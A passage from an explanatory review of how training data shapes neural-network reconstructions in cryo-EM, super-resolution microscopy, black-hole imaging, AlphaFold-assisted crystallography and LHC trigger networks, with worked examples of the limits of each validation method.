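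Scientists also judge a map by whether it shows the features its resolution should reveal, such as the shapes of side chains. Kimanius and colleagues warn that a richer prior could make this check less informative. If a network draws side chains wherever it recognises a protein chain, they are as likely to appear in a wrong map as in a right one, so the likelihood ratio falls towards one. They expect the field to keep debating how much knowledge to use in reconstruction and how much to reserve for validation. Meanwhile, developers have been building more general priors. *CryoLVM* describes a 2024 model, CryoFM, that learned the general appearance of density maps and can serve as a prior for several tasks.

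### The discussion of April 2026

Practitioners have disagreed for some time about how to treat such maps. In *Structural refinment by DeepEMhancer map*, a thread on a cryo-EM user forum, one contributor regards a DeepEMhancer map as just another locally filtered map. Another considers DeepEMhancer fundamentally different from filters based on half-maps and objects to people depositing its maps as primary data.

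On 13 April 2026, the head of a structural biology facility in Milan posted *Looking for feedback on deep learning-based post-processing* to two large mailing lists (Swuec, 2026). He asked whether anyone had maps with clear signs of hallucination, whether authors must deposit a network-processed map if their paper includes one, and how to prove that a loop visible only in such a map is real. His own institute can use structural proteomics, which obtains structural information from proteins by other means, but he asked what laboratories without it should do. He is an experienced user and reviewer, so his need to ask suggests that the field had no widely known standard for any of the first three questions.

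Schmid (2026), a researcher at the SLAC laboratory in California, answered the question about deposition most directly. He argues that deposited images and maps, raw or sharpened, should come from data and mathematical algorithms so that others can reproduce them. He considers a map made by AI to be an interpretation based on "experience", like a human expert's, and just as capable of being useful or misleading. He accepts such maps in figures if they are labeled and preferably shown next to the map derived from the data, so that readers can discuss why a feature appears in only one of the two. He says even networks trained only on the data set at hand rely on "experience", because their equations also contain assumptions.

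Some published work already shows both kinds of map. *Reanalysis of cryo-EM data reveals ALK-cytokine assemblies* used Blush during refinement, then displayed both a conventionally sharpened map and one processed by DeepEMhancer. Readers can compare the two maps to see what DeepEMhancer changed, but not what Blush changed, because Blush influenced the alignment behind both. Isolating the effect of Blush would require refining the same images again without it.

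Showing the conventional and processed maps side by side also does not settle whether a new loop is real. If the loop is faint in the conventional map and clear in the processed one, the network may have uncovered real signal or filled in the loop based on its training. If the conventional map shows nothing there, the processed map alone is weak evidence, and the loop needs support from a source independent of the network's training, such as Swuec's proteomics or a new data set with a stronger signal.

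Deposited half-maps help others check a result, but the check is imperfect even when no network was involved. *Preserving Information and Integrity in Cryo-EM* points out that modern programs use weights that the deposited half-maps do not retain, so a resolution recalculated from them can be too high or too low. It proposes depositing the results as Fourier components instead.

Schmid's other reason for keeping AI maps out of the archive is that developers might train new networks on them. A false feature produced by one network would then become part of the next one's ground truth. Some training sets already use processed targets. *A labeled dataset for AI-based cryo-EM map enhancement* offers maps that match known atomic structures more closely than the deposited originals do. In one example, agreement with the structure extends to 1.27 Å, compared with 2.43 Å for the experimental map.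 A network trained on such targets learns to produce maps that match the atomic model, including any mistakes in it.

Blush avoided most of this because its developers trained it on unfiltered half-maps, which sharpening networks normally do not alter. Half-maps from a refinement that used Blush look equally raw, but the images behind them were aligned using the network's references. Anyone training a successor on the archive would need to know which entries came from such refinements.

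## Tests against sharper images: light microscopy

Light microscopists can often get the ground truth that cryo-EM researchers lack. They scan a specimen quickly, scan it again more slowly or with a sharper instrument, and compare a network's version of the first scan with the second. This works only for detail that some instrument can record, so developers who promise finer detail have to test it on simulations or very simple specimens.

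### The diffraction limit

Light is a wave, so even a perfect lens blurs a glowing molecule into a spot, whose shape is called the point spread function. By the traditional Rayleigh criterion, a microscope can distinguish two molecules if they are at least 0.61λ/NA apart, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, expresses how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For yellow light of 580 nanometres (nm) and an excellent lens with an NA of 1.4, the limit is 253 nm, which is larger than many structures in cells. The blur completely removes repeating patterns finer than about 200 nm, so these patterns lie in the null space.

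Some microscopes get past the diffraction limit by recording extra physical information. Stimulated emission depletion (STED) microscopy uses a second laser to switch off the dye around the edge of the illuminated spot, so that only the centre glows. Localisation microscopy uses dyes that blink, so only a few well-separated molecules are lit in any one frame. Software finds the centre of each spot and builds a map from thousands of frames. These methods need more time, more light or special equipment.

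A super-resolution network instead predicts the sharp image from a blurred one, without any new measurement. It learns from its training examples which of the many possible sharp images is most likely, as Belthangady and Royer explained in *Applications, Promises, and Pitfalls of Deep Learning for Fluorescence Image Reconstruction* (2019). A network trained on mitochondria will therefore turn an ambiguous smudge into the structure that such smudges usually are in mitochondria. This is a good guess only if the specimen resembles the training examples.

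### The first restoration networks

Loic Royer helped develop CARE, the early network for images taken with few photons. *Content-Aware Image Restoration* (Weigert, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) reported that, besides removing noise, CARE could restore nearly equal sharpness in all directions from up to ten times fewer samples along the microscope's axis. It also reported that CARE could resolve tubes and granules smaller than the diffraction limit, at 20 times the frame rate of the best existing methods. The finest detail in these images of tubes has to come from what the network learned about tubes in training.

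In their review, Belthangady and Royer asked whether a network could reveal structures absent from its training data, and how dangerous it was to infer details that the data do not support. They also expected then-new methods such as Noise2Noise and Noise2Void to make denoising networks more widely usable. Chanda and colleagues report that these networks have since become more widely usable in routine microscopy. According to Janelia's practical guide *Image Restoration*, microscope makers such as Leica, Zeiss and Nikon now include image restoration in their products. Researchers have also begun to check specific structures instead of overall image quality.

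### Missing branches in teeth

Dentin, the tissue beneath a tooth's enamel, contains a network of channels. The main channels, called tubules, are 1 to 3 micrometres wide, and side branches 0.3 to 0.7 micrometres wide connect them. Fluid flowing through the channels may be part of how teeth sense mechanical stimuli, so researchers want to know which channels connect. A confocal microscope, which scans a focused laser across the specimen, can resolve the branches. But it takes 264 seconds to scan a square 0.2 millimetres wide, and the network varies over larger distances.

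Anderson, Chatelain and colleagues (2025), in *Biology-driven assessment of deep learning super-resolution imaging of the porosity network*, tested whether neural networks could make faster scans good enough to use. They scanned regions of two human molars with 100 nm pixels, then with 200, 400 and 800 nm pixels (×2, ×4 and ×8). The coarse scans took 46, 23 and 13 seconds, the last being about 20 times faster than the 100 nm scan. At ×8, the pixels are wider than the network's branches, so a thin branch can fall between two scan lines.

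The researchers recorded each coarse image immediately before its sharp counterpart, without moving the specimen, and corrected the remaining drift in software. Both images in each pair were therefore real recordings, whereas many other studies make the coarse image by blurring the sharp one on a computer, which may not reproduce the faults of a fast scan.

They trained four well-known networks on one tooth and tested them on the other. RCAN, FSRCNN and pix2pix learned from matched pairs of coarse and sharp images. CycleGAN received the same images with the pairs shuffled, so it had to learn what sharp images look like in general and how to make coarse images look like them.

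For the comparison, the researchers filtered each image for tube-like shapes, converted it to black and white, and identified its connected components, which are groups of touching white pixels. They then checked which components of the sharp image each network had reproduced, lost, merged or split, and which it had added. About 90 per cent matched at ×2 but only about 60 per cent at ×8, with no significant difference between the networks at ×8. The networks differed more in the errors they made:

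| Network | Components missing | False components |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | under 10% throughout | the most, rising sharply at ×8 |
| pix2pix | about 20% throughout | few until ×8 |
| RCAN | many more at ×8 | under 5% even at ×8 |
| FSRCNN | many more beyond ×2 | few until ×8 |

CycleGAN lost few components, so most of those it failed to match at ×8 must have merged or broken apart. Merging can make channels that are separate in the tooth appear connected.

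The components missing from the other three networks' images were mainly the smallest and faintest branches. Some of the CycleGAN components counted as false turned out to be real branches that were too faint for the analysis to detect in the sharp image, but more were noise. Anderson and colleagues suggest filtering out these small specks by size, though this could also remove fragments of real branches.

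They also traced the channels through the whole image stack to see how they connected in three dimensions. All the networks preserved the tubules well, apart from some losses by RCAN at ×8. CycleGAN, pix2pix and RCAN also preserved the number and total length of the branches well up to ×4. At ×8, CycleGAN produced too many separate pieces and dead ends, while pix2pix stayed within about 10 per cent of the correct values. But these are totals, so errors can cancel. A network that misses 20 of 100 branches and adds 20 false ones still produces the right number.

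The comparison between networks also depends on the brightness thresholds used. CycleGAN drew channels larger and brighter than they were, so the researchers set higher thresholds for its images than for the others. Different thresholds would have changed CycleGAN's balance of missing and false components.

### Why standard image scores disagreed

The networks ranked quite differently on standard image scores. RCAN did best, with a structural similarity above 0.9, while CycleGAN stayed below 0.7 although it had lost the fewest components. FSRCNN often scored about as well as pix2pix, despite losing many branches at ×4 and ×8.

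A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a faint branch is 5 units brighter than its background. A network that deletes the branch is wrong by 5 units in each of its pixels. A network that draws the branch in the right place but 50 units brighter than the background is wrong by 45 units, so its squared error is 81 times larger. CycleGAN tended to make the second error, drawing faint branches almost as bright as tubules. The score would be appropriate for measuring how much dye each channel holds, but it is misleading for tracing connections.

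Soltaninezhad, Corbetta and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning Model for Cross-Modality Super-Resolution in Fluorescence Microscopy*, used 42 real image pairs to train networks to turn confocal images of mitochondria into STED images. The unprocessed confocal images had an average structural similarity of 0.735 to the STED images, and a basic network's output scored only 0.746. A badly tuned version had twice the basic network's mean squared error but almost the same structural similarity, 0.745.

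One alternative is to compare each small patch of an image separately with the reference, as Kc and colleagues do for medical scans. The dentin analysis goes further by checking the feature the biologist wants to study, but it has to be redesigned for each type of specimen.

### Resolving molecules 35 nm apart

Dostálová, Vašinka and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-free single-frame super-resolution fluorescence microscopy*, report a network that can resolve molecules 35 nm apart, about a seventh of the Rayleigh distance. It needs a single frame with a 150-millisecond exposure, whereas localisation microscopy usually needs thousands of frames.

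The team trained the network on nearly 500,000 simulated pairs of sharp and blurred images. Each sharp image contained 1 to 25 glowing points in random positions, and the simulation blurred it and added noise to make the other. The prior is therefore that specimens consist of separate points, which makes the inverse problem much easier. With the team's microscope, the blurred spot of one molecule has a standard deviation of about 84 nm. Two equally bright molecules 35 nm apart produce a spot only about 2 per cent wider along the line between them. If the specimen can contain only points, and there is enough light, this slight widening is enough to show that there are two molecules.

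But a single glowing rod 61 nm long would widen the spot by the same 2 per cent. A network trained only on points would probably draw the rod as separate molecules.

The 35 nm figure comes from simulations. The researchers moved two equally bright points apart in small steps and counted them as resolved once the brightness between them dipped by 26.3 per cent. At high signal-to-noise ratios, the points were resolved at a separation of 0.138 times the Rayleigh distance, which is 35 nm for their microscope.

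They also obtained ground truth from an experiment. They embedded molecules of terrylene, a fluorescent dye, in a thin plastic film and recorded a video as the molecules gradually and permanently stopped glowing. In the last frame, only a few isolated molecules still glowed, so the researchers could locate each one. They subtracted this frame from the one before it to isolate further molecules, and repeated the process back to the first and most crowded frame.

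The network received only that first frame. On two of three such image sequences, its mean absolute error was about a third lower than that of the best of three established methods, and on the third it was 5 per cent lower. Dostálová and colleagues acknowledge that two of those methods would have done notably better with the full sequence. The errors are averages over whole images, so they support the method in general but do not confirm the 35 nm figure.

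The team also tried the network on mouse intestine, with a dye marking the chromatin (the packed DNA and protein in cell nuclei). In a dim region, the network found many more glowing points than two other methods. The extra points could be real molecules or false detections, since there was no independent count to compare them with.

*Uncertainty-Aware Localization Microscopy by Variational Diffusion* (Seitz and Liu, 2026) addresses the ambiguity of crowded images by modelling a distribution of possible solutions instead of returning one. This distribution can show a user when several arrangements of molecules fit the image, but it would not reveal a rod if the model had learned only from points.

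### Training without matched pairs

Matched pairs are especially hard to obtain in living cells, where structures move between recordings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised learning for multiplexing super-resolution confocal microscopy*, make the blurred image from sharp ones instead. They overlay two or three STED images, each showing one kind of structure, such as mitochondria or microtubules (fibres that help a cell keep its shape). They then blur the result and add noise to imitate a confocal image with every structure in the same colour. The network learns to recover the separate sharp images. The researchers call this self-supervised because the input and target come from the same images, but unlike Noise2Void, it needs sharp images.

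In these artificial pairs, the blurred and sharp images line up exactly, so the network cannot learn errors caused by movement or misalignment. The team can also stain each structure in its own specimen, which avoids the incomplete staining that can occur when one cell takes up several dyes.

Most of the other errors occurred where structures overlapped, and errors increased when the image contained three kinds of structure instead of two. In a test with simple drawings, the network could separate very similar shapes but failed when both layers contained identical lines. The overlaid images come from different cells, so they do not show how the structures touch or stay apart in a living cell, which is what biologists would use the method to study.

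On real confocal images, the output had a resolution of about 95 nm, close to the 85 nm of the STED images. However, Chen and colleagues calculated the 95 nm figure from the output itself, so it measures how fine the detail is, not whether the detail is correct.

### Blurring the output back

When no sharper image exists, a microscopist can still use the forward model to blur the network's output to the original resolution, then compare the result with the recorded image. Two common scores for this comparison are the resolution-scaled Pearson coefficient, which measures how well the two images correlate, with 1 as a perfect match, and the resolution-scaled error, which measures how much they differ.

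As with the two-pixel camera, this comparison cannot detect errors in the null space. Suppose the microscope's blur replaces each value in a row of pixels with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Away from the ends of the row, the stripes 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 and a uniform row of 4s both blur to 4. The network's blurred output would therefore match the recorded image there even if the network added stripes to a uniform specimen or smoothed away real ones.

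The check does catch a false bright spot. A single 8 in a row of 4s blurs to 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, which differs from the recorded row. A failed check is therefore good evidence of an error if the blur is known accurately. It is less reassuring when an image passes if it shows fine repeating structures such as cristae (the folds inside mitochondria), which can look much like the stripes in this example.

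Chen and colleagues also stained structures in separate colours, so they could compare each of the network's separated images with a confocal image of the same structure. The average correlation was 0.871. This more informative check tests whether the network assigned material to the right structure, but still only at confocal resolution.

Soltaninezhad and colleagues instead built the microscope's blur into the training. At best, this raised the structural similarity from 0.746 to 0.755. It also brought the amount of fine detail much closer to that in STED images, but measuring the amount does not test whether the detail is in the right place. When they gave the blur term too much weight, they got the badly tuned network with twice the mean squared error.

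### Structures absent from the training images

Belthangady and Royer's question about new structures is still largely open because most tests use familiar ones. Anderson and colleagues tested their networks on a second tooth, but in the same type of region, within 0.3 millimetres of the enamel. Their results support using such networks to map tubules in similar dentin but show that faint branches need checking even there. The researchers doubt that the trained networks would work as well in other teeth or other parts of a tooth.

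Dostálová and colleagues tested the network under unfamiliar microscope conditions. Its error hardly changed with lenses of different numerical apertures, or with moderate amounts of three of the four lens distortions they tried. The specimens in these tests still consisted of points, so the results do not show how the network would handle a rod or a sheet.

*DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae* describes a network that restores cristae in images of living cells. It warns that using the network on other specimens may give invalid results. The developers retrained the network ten times with different training data and got consistent predictions, which they present as evidence of reliability. But all ten training sets came from the same 24 images, so the networks could share an error caused by those images.

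A biologist who suspects a new structure can record a few regions with a sharper instrument and check whether the network reproduces the structure, as the dentin researchers did for branches. If the structure is too small, too short-lived or too sensitive to light for that instrument, the biologist has no sharper image to compare with.

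## Experiments that change the training data: black-hole images and protein structures

Astronomers can't check their images of black holes against sharper ones, because none exist. But they can reconstruct an image from the same raw data several times, each time with a network trained on different images, and attribute the features that appear every time to the data rather than to the training images.

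The two-pixel camera shows why comparing networks trained on different data can work without ground truth. Given a reading of 10, a network trained on spots in the left pixel returns (10, 0), and one trained on spots in the right pixel returns (0, 10). The total is 10 both times, but the split between the pixels changes, so the comparison separates what the camera measured from what the training data supplied. Balanov and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they retrained the particle picker Topaz on ribosomes, and black-hole researchers have run much more extensive ones.

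### A telescope with gaps

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) combines radio telescopes around the world. Its main targets are M87*, the giant black hole in the galaxy M87, and Sagittarius A*, the one at the centre of the Milky Way. Each pair of telescopes measures one spatial frequency of the image at a time, and pairs further apart measure finer detail. The Earth's rotation slowly changes which frequency each pair measures.

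In April 2017, seven telescopes at five sites observed M87*. Five sites form ten pairs, so the data cover only a few thin curves in the frequency plane, much less than an accelerated MRI scan covers.

The phases also contain errors, because each telescope adds an unknown shift. Astronomers cancel these shifts by adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes, which gives a closure phase. Suppose the true phases for the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A are 10, 20 and −25 degrees. An error of 40 degrees at B changes them to 50, −20 and −25, but the sum is still 5. Seven telescopes yield 21 phases at any moment but only 15 independent closure phases, so some information is lost.

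The EHT team made its first images with programs that assumed only general properties of the image, such as smoothness, compactness and no negative brightness. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that these programs did not rely on simulations of black holes. Errors in the simulations could therefore affect what physicists inferred from the images, but not the images themselves.

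### PRIMO's sharper ring

In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023) reprocessed the 2017 data with PRIMO, a method that learned from more than 30,000 simulated images of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. These general relativistic magnetohydrodynamics (GRMHD) simulations assume Einstein's theory of gravity.

PRIMO uses machine learning but not a neural network. It finds patterns whose weighted sums reproduce the training images. To reconstruct an image, it adjusts the weights of 20 of these patterns, along with the image's size and rotation, until the result matches the telescope data. Each pattern ties measured frequencies to unmeasured ones. If a pattern has strength 10 at a measured frequency and 4 at an unmeasured one, a reading of 20 at the first implies a value of 8 at the second, although the data would fit equally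 well if the true value were 0.

The resulting ring has a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds (a degree contains 3.6 billion microarcseconds) and a width of 9.6 ± 0.5 microarcseconds. The width is less than a quarter of the diameter, whereas earlier analyses could only limit it to at most about half. The data that constrain the width come from the most widely separated telescopes. Coverage is thinnest at those separations, so the simulations matter most there.

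There is still a good argument for training on simulations. The methods paper, *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022), notes that simulations predict steep changes in brightness near a black hole, so a general preference for smooth images may be wrong. PRIMO can also reconstruct simulated black holes whose spin differs from that of the training set. Doboszewski and Elder describe another test in which researchers replaced the simulations with random compact blobs. The method could still reconstruct black-hole images, but it needed more patterns.

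### Tests of relativity that become circular

General relativity predicts the size of a black hole's shadow, the dark region inside the ring. For a black hole that does not rotate, the shadow's angular diameter is

2√27 GM/(c²D) ≈ 10.4 GM/(c²D)

where G is the gravitational constant, c the speed of light, M the mass and D the distance. Physicists can test the theory by comparing this prediction, using a mass estimated from the motion of stars, with the ring in the image.

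PRIMO does not fix the overall size of the image, so it does not by itself make this test circular. Medeiros and colleagues also estimate the diameter without using an image. A thin ring produces almost no signal at certain telescope separations, and from the shortest of these separations they calculate a diameter of about 42 microarcseconds.

The bright ring does not exactly trace the edge of the black hole's shadow, but in simulations the edge falls somewhere within the ring's width, even under some alternatives to Einstein's theory. A narrower ring therefore leaves less uncertainty about the shadow's size. If a test of relativity uses PRIMO's ring width of 9.6 microarcseconds to set that uncertainty, its margin of error depends partly on simulations that assume relativity. The real ring could be wider, in which case the margin of error would be too small.

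Tests of the ring's fine shape or the sharpness of its inner edge have a more direct problem, because every training image obeys relativity and PRIMO therefore tends to fill in fine detail that obeys it too. Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on any detail finer than the array can resolve, since no independent method can yet check it. Medeiros and colleagues published both the sharp image and a version blurred to the array's resolution.

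Agreement about the black hole's mass also needs careful interpretation, because the training images were based on an assumed mass of 6.5 billion solar masses. Doboszewski and Elder trace that figure partly to the EHT's first analysis of the same 2017 data.

### One black hole, four priors

Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, trained the same kind of diffusion model on four collections of images:

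- 45,000 photographs of animals and everyday objects
- 100,000 images from GRMHD simulations
- 9,070 images from a simpler model of gas around a black hole, which produces plain crescents
- 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces

They first tried the models on simulated observations of known objects. When the object was two separate blobs, the reconstruction based on everyday photographs had a correlation of 0.94 with the true image, compared with 0.49 for the one based on GRMHD simulations, which strongly favour a thin central ring. Both fitted the closure phases about equally well, so a scientist could not have told from the fit which one was wrong.

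The researchers then applied all four models to the real observations of M87*. The table gives the average and typical spread for 6 April 2017, the day with the most scans. An asymmetry of 0 means an evenly bright ring.

| Feature | Everyday photographs | GRMHD simulations | Crescent model | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (microarcseconds) | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 42.6 ± 2.3 | 41.7 ± 8.1 |
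| Direction of brightest part (degrees) | 170 ± 13 | 150 ± 15 | 152 ± 17 | 157 ± 18 |
| Asymmetry | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.07 |
| Width (microarcseconds) | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 19.7 ± 4.2 | 15.1 ± 6.6 |
| Brightness of centre relative to ring | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |

The ring persisted, as did its diameter, its asymmetry and the direction of its brightest part. The ring's width more than doubled between the GRMHD and crescent models, and the relative brightness of the centre varied about twelvefold.

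The ring itself is the most convincing result, because nothing in the photographs or faces would bias a model towards a black hole. The model trained on faces made the ring out of an eye. The agreement on diameter is less impressive for the GRMHD model, whose training rings all measured between 35 and 48 microarcseconds. But the model trained on photographs, which contained no such range of rings, gave the same average diameter.

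The GRMHD model gave widths of 8.9 to 10.0 microarcseconds on the four days, a range that includes PRIMO's 9.6, and the other three models gave larger average widths on every day. PRIMO's uncertainty of ±0.5 describes how much the width varies among images built from the same 20 patterns. It doesn't include the effect of choosing other training images, which is many times larger in these results. The comparison isn't exact, because PRIMO also used brightness measurements that Feng and colleagues left out to avoid calibration assumptions.

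A feature can also change because a prior is bad rather than because the data don't constrain it. On 10 April, the day with the fewest scans, the model trained on faces gave a diameter of 55.0 ± 15.8 microarcseconds. In a test on one simulated black hole, the crescent model overestimated a diameter that the other models recovered.

A faint patch southwest of the ring is harder to judge. It appeared with the models trained on photographs, GRMHD simulations and faces, but not with the crescent model. Its absence there is only weak evidence against it, because the crescent model can produce hardly anything outside the ring. The patch's brightness differed among the other three models, and Feng and colleagues conclude that it depends on the prior. PRIMO's image has an extended feature towards the south, which Medeiros and colleagues say may be real, though the data do not require it.

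### The spin of Sagittarius A*

Some networks estimate a black hole's properties directly from the telescope data, without first reconstructing an image. In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III*, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on synthetic observations of GRMHD simulations and applied them to the 2017 data. For Sagittarius A*, they inferred a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, and a spin axis 20 to 40 degrees from our line of sight.

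Another network learned from simulations of black holes in an alternative theory of gravity. It inferred nearly the same orientation on the sky (about 135 degrees, compared with 106 to 137 under Einstein's theory) and a similar value for a parameter that controls the electrons' temperature (16, compared with 14). The inferred orientation therefore doesn't seem to depend much on assuming Einstein's theory. But this experiment can't test the high spin inferred earlier, because none of the black holes in the alternative simulations rotated.

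A further experiment suggests that the spin estimate depends on assuming that the black hole has little or no electric charge. Using only total brightness data, a network trained on ordinary simulations learned to estimate spin with an error of about 10 per cent. When the simulated black holes could also carry a charge, the network failed to learn any of the properties. Janssen and colleagues attribute its failure to learn spin to the similar effects of charge and spin on the data. Physicists have good reasons to expect almost no charge on a real black hole, and the published spin estimate also used polarised light, which the charged simulations lacked. The estimate still relies on that expectation about charge as well as on the telescope data.

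Small changes in training also affected the results. Two equally good networks that differed only in training length (50 or 60 rounds) gave inclinations of 29 and 162 degrees, which correspond to gas circling in opposite directions on the sky. The researchers preferred 162 degrees because observations with other instruments had shown clockwise motion, so the direction is not an independent result of the network. For M87*, the estimated spins clustered at −0.5 and −0.94, two neighbouring values in the training set. The minus sign means that the gas orbits against the black hole's spin. The researchers think the true value probably lies between the two.

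Doboszewski and Elder raise a more basic objection to training on these simulations. In 2022, the EHT Collaboration compared its models of Sagittarius A* with 11 observed properties, and no model matched all of them. Six less conventional models passed at first but failed when the researchers ran the simulations for longer. Nobody knows whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods are at fault. A network trained only on such models will return the properties of a model even if none of them is right.

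Janssen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their networks gave less certain results for the real data than for simulated test data, which they take as a sign of missing physics or too few combinations of properties in the training set. They consider the simulations the best available. Their result agrees with several other estimates of a high spin, but they cite a 2024 analysis by Joshi and colleagues whose results favored gas orbiting against the black hole's spin.

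*A deep learning algorithm for black hole spin estimation* (2026) describes such inferences as an emerging trend and presents its own network, trained on models of bright spots orbiting the black hole. If a network trained on orbiting spots and one trained on turbulent gas gave the same result, that result would depend less on how the gas was modeled. It would still depend on any assumptions about gravity that the two models share.

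### When AI proposes the protein

In structural biology, the hypothesis can come from AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

X-ray crystallography seems ideal for testing a predicted protein structure, but its detector records only the magnitudes of the waves that a crystal scatters. It loses their phases, which largely determine the shapes in an image. Scientists can borrow phases from a similar structure, a method called molecular replacement.

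A row of four pixels shows how borrowed phases can mislead. The objects (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0) have identical Fourier magnitudes: 3, √5, 1 and √5. If the crystal contains the first object and a scientist borrows phases from the second, the resulting map shows the second exactly. This example is extreme, because a real protein gives thousands of magnitudes and a wrong model usually fails to match many of them. Even so, the map is still biased towards the model that supplied the phases.

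Published crystallographic maps tend to favour the structures deposited with them, so testing AlphaFold's predictions against those maps would be unfair. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) instead used maps made without reference to the deposited models. They concluded that the predictions speed up experimental structure determination but do not replace it.

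Later systems raise the same concern. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, notes that AlphaFold 3 can generate detailed structure where none exists. He thinks physical constraints in training and screening for errors afterwards can keep such mistakes from misleading scientists. AlphaFold's confidence scores help with that screening, but they are not an independent measurement, because the system learned to produce both the scores and the structures from much the same archive.

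### Predictions inside the experiment

Scientists now use AlphaFold's predictions to make the maps that could test them. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that molecular replacement succeeded with these predictions where every search model from the PDB had failed, and even for a protein with a new fold. The two main crystallography packages, CCP4 and PHENIX, convert AlphaFold's confidence scores into estimates of the uncertainty in each atom's position. This reduces the influence of doubtful parts of a prediction if the scores identify them correctly. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* adds that predictions extend the method to proteins with no known relatives in the PDB. Scientists also have the least other evidence to compare with for these proteins.

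*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a PHENIX tool that repeatedly alternates between prediction and model building, starting from the protein's sequence and the crystallographic data. The method works because new data can correct the prediction in each round. Where the data are weak, however, the prediction can remain only because nothing contradicts it.

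A map phased with a prediction is biased towards that prediction, so a clear mismatch between the two is strong evidence that the prediction is wrong. A match is weaker evidence that the prediction is right, especially in a loop or side chain that the data barely constrain.

Cryo-EM maps contain phases, but predictions can still enter the structure during model building. *Connecting the dots* reviews about 50 deep-learning tools for this step. Those that use structural templates can carry a prediction into the final model. At lower resolutions, map features are harder to interpret, and deposited models often contain errors.

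Those models can then become training data. In 2025, the cryo-EM archive received 8,893 maps, and scientists deposited atomic models for 5,571 of them. Suppose that AlphaFold misplaces a loop, the map is too blurred there to correct it, and a laboratory deposits the result. A later predictor or model builder trained on the archive would learn from the misplaced loop as if it were an experimental result, and might place a similar one in another protein. Schmid's objection to depositing AI-made maps also applies to these atomic models, but the loop's source is harder to see because a model file looks the same whether a prediction or the data determined an atom's position.

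Most mistakes are corrected where the data are clear, so the errors that return this way are concentrated in flexible, blurred or unusual regions. A researcher could look for them by building a structure from the same map with two versions of a tool, one trained on the whole archive and the other only on structures deposited before AlphaFold's 2021 release. Differences between the two results would show where newer deposits had influenced the model, although some differences would come from the smaller training set.

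### Errors that every version shares

Changing the prior cannot reveal an error that every reconstruction shares. If x is the true object, c is the shared error, and pᵢ is the error specific to prior i, then the reconstruction with prior i is x + c + pᵢ. The difference between reconstructions i and j is pᵢ − pⱼ, because c cancels however large it is.

Feng and colleagues found such an error in their own tests. When they simulated observations of a uniformly bright ring, the reconstructions with all four priors showed one side as slightly brighter. The priors differed greatly, but the reconstructions used the same telescope positions, the same algorithm, and shared assumptions about the field of view and a compact object near its centre.

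In an article for the magazine XRDS (2024), Feng and Bouman describe features that stay the same across assumptions as "consistent, and therefore trustworthy". That rule is reasonable for the ring of M87*, but it fails for the simulated ring, whose asymmetry was consistent but false.

Closure phases can be used to check the real asymmetry of M87* without an image. Apart from noise, an evenly bright ring can produce only closure phases of 0 or 180 degrees, so other values show that the object is uneven, whatever the prior. Medeiros and colleagues attribute the consistently brighter south of PRIMO's ring to tight constraints from closure phases measured in the smallest triangles of telescopes.

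Protein researchers have a similar option. They can add heavy atoms to a crystal, or measure it with X-rays of several wavelengths, and calculate phases from the differences in scattering. This takes more work than calculating phases from an AlphaFold prediction, but the phases then come from measurements of the crystal.

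## Machine-learning triggers in operation at the Large Hadron Collider

Astronomers could reconstruct M87* with four different priors because they had kept the raw data. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), triggers discard nearly all collisions within microseconds, so nobody can reanalyze those collisions with a different network. Since 2024, the CMS experiment has based some of its decisions about which collisions to keep on neural networks that detect unusual ones.

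### Why detectors discard most collisions

Bunches of protons could cross inside CMS 40 million times a second, but some places in the beam are empty, so the actual number is at most about 30 million. Dozens of protons may collide in a single crossing, and CMS has nearly 100 million electronic channels to register what comes out. The SMARTHEP Network notes that recording everything would be impossible, and also largely pointless because most collisions produce only particles that physicists already understand.

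The first-level trigger at CMS cuts the 40 million crossings a second to 100,000. It has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli's *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). It uses data from the muon detectors and the calorimeters, which measure particles' energy. The software stage keeps about 9,000 of the accepted events (records of single crossings) each second, according to Moallemi's *Particle-Based Representation Learning for Anomaly Detection in the CMS High-Level Trigger* (2026).

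The conventional first stage consists of 141 purpose-built algorithms, and an event passes if any of them accepts it. Many accept an event only if it contains a particle or jet (a spray of particles from a quark or gluon) above a certain transverse momentum, the momentum at right angles to the beam. Without such thresholds, ordinary collisions would overwhelm the next stage. But if a new particle decays only into low-momentum particles, the LHC could produce it for years without any of the algorithms accepting the events that contain it.

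### How AXOL1TL and CICADA score a collision

CMS has added two networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to its first trigger stage. Both are based on autoencoders, which compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. The developers train them on zero-bias data, which are collisions recorded at random. Because so few numbers have to describe the whole event, the network learns to reconstruct common patterns well and rare ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

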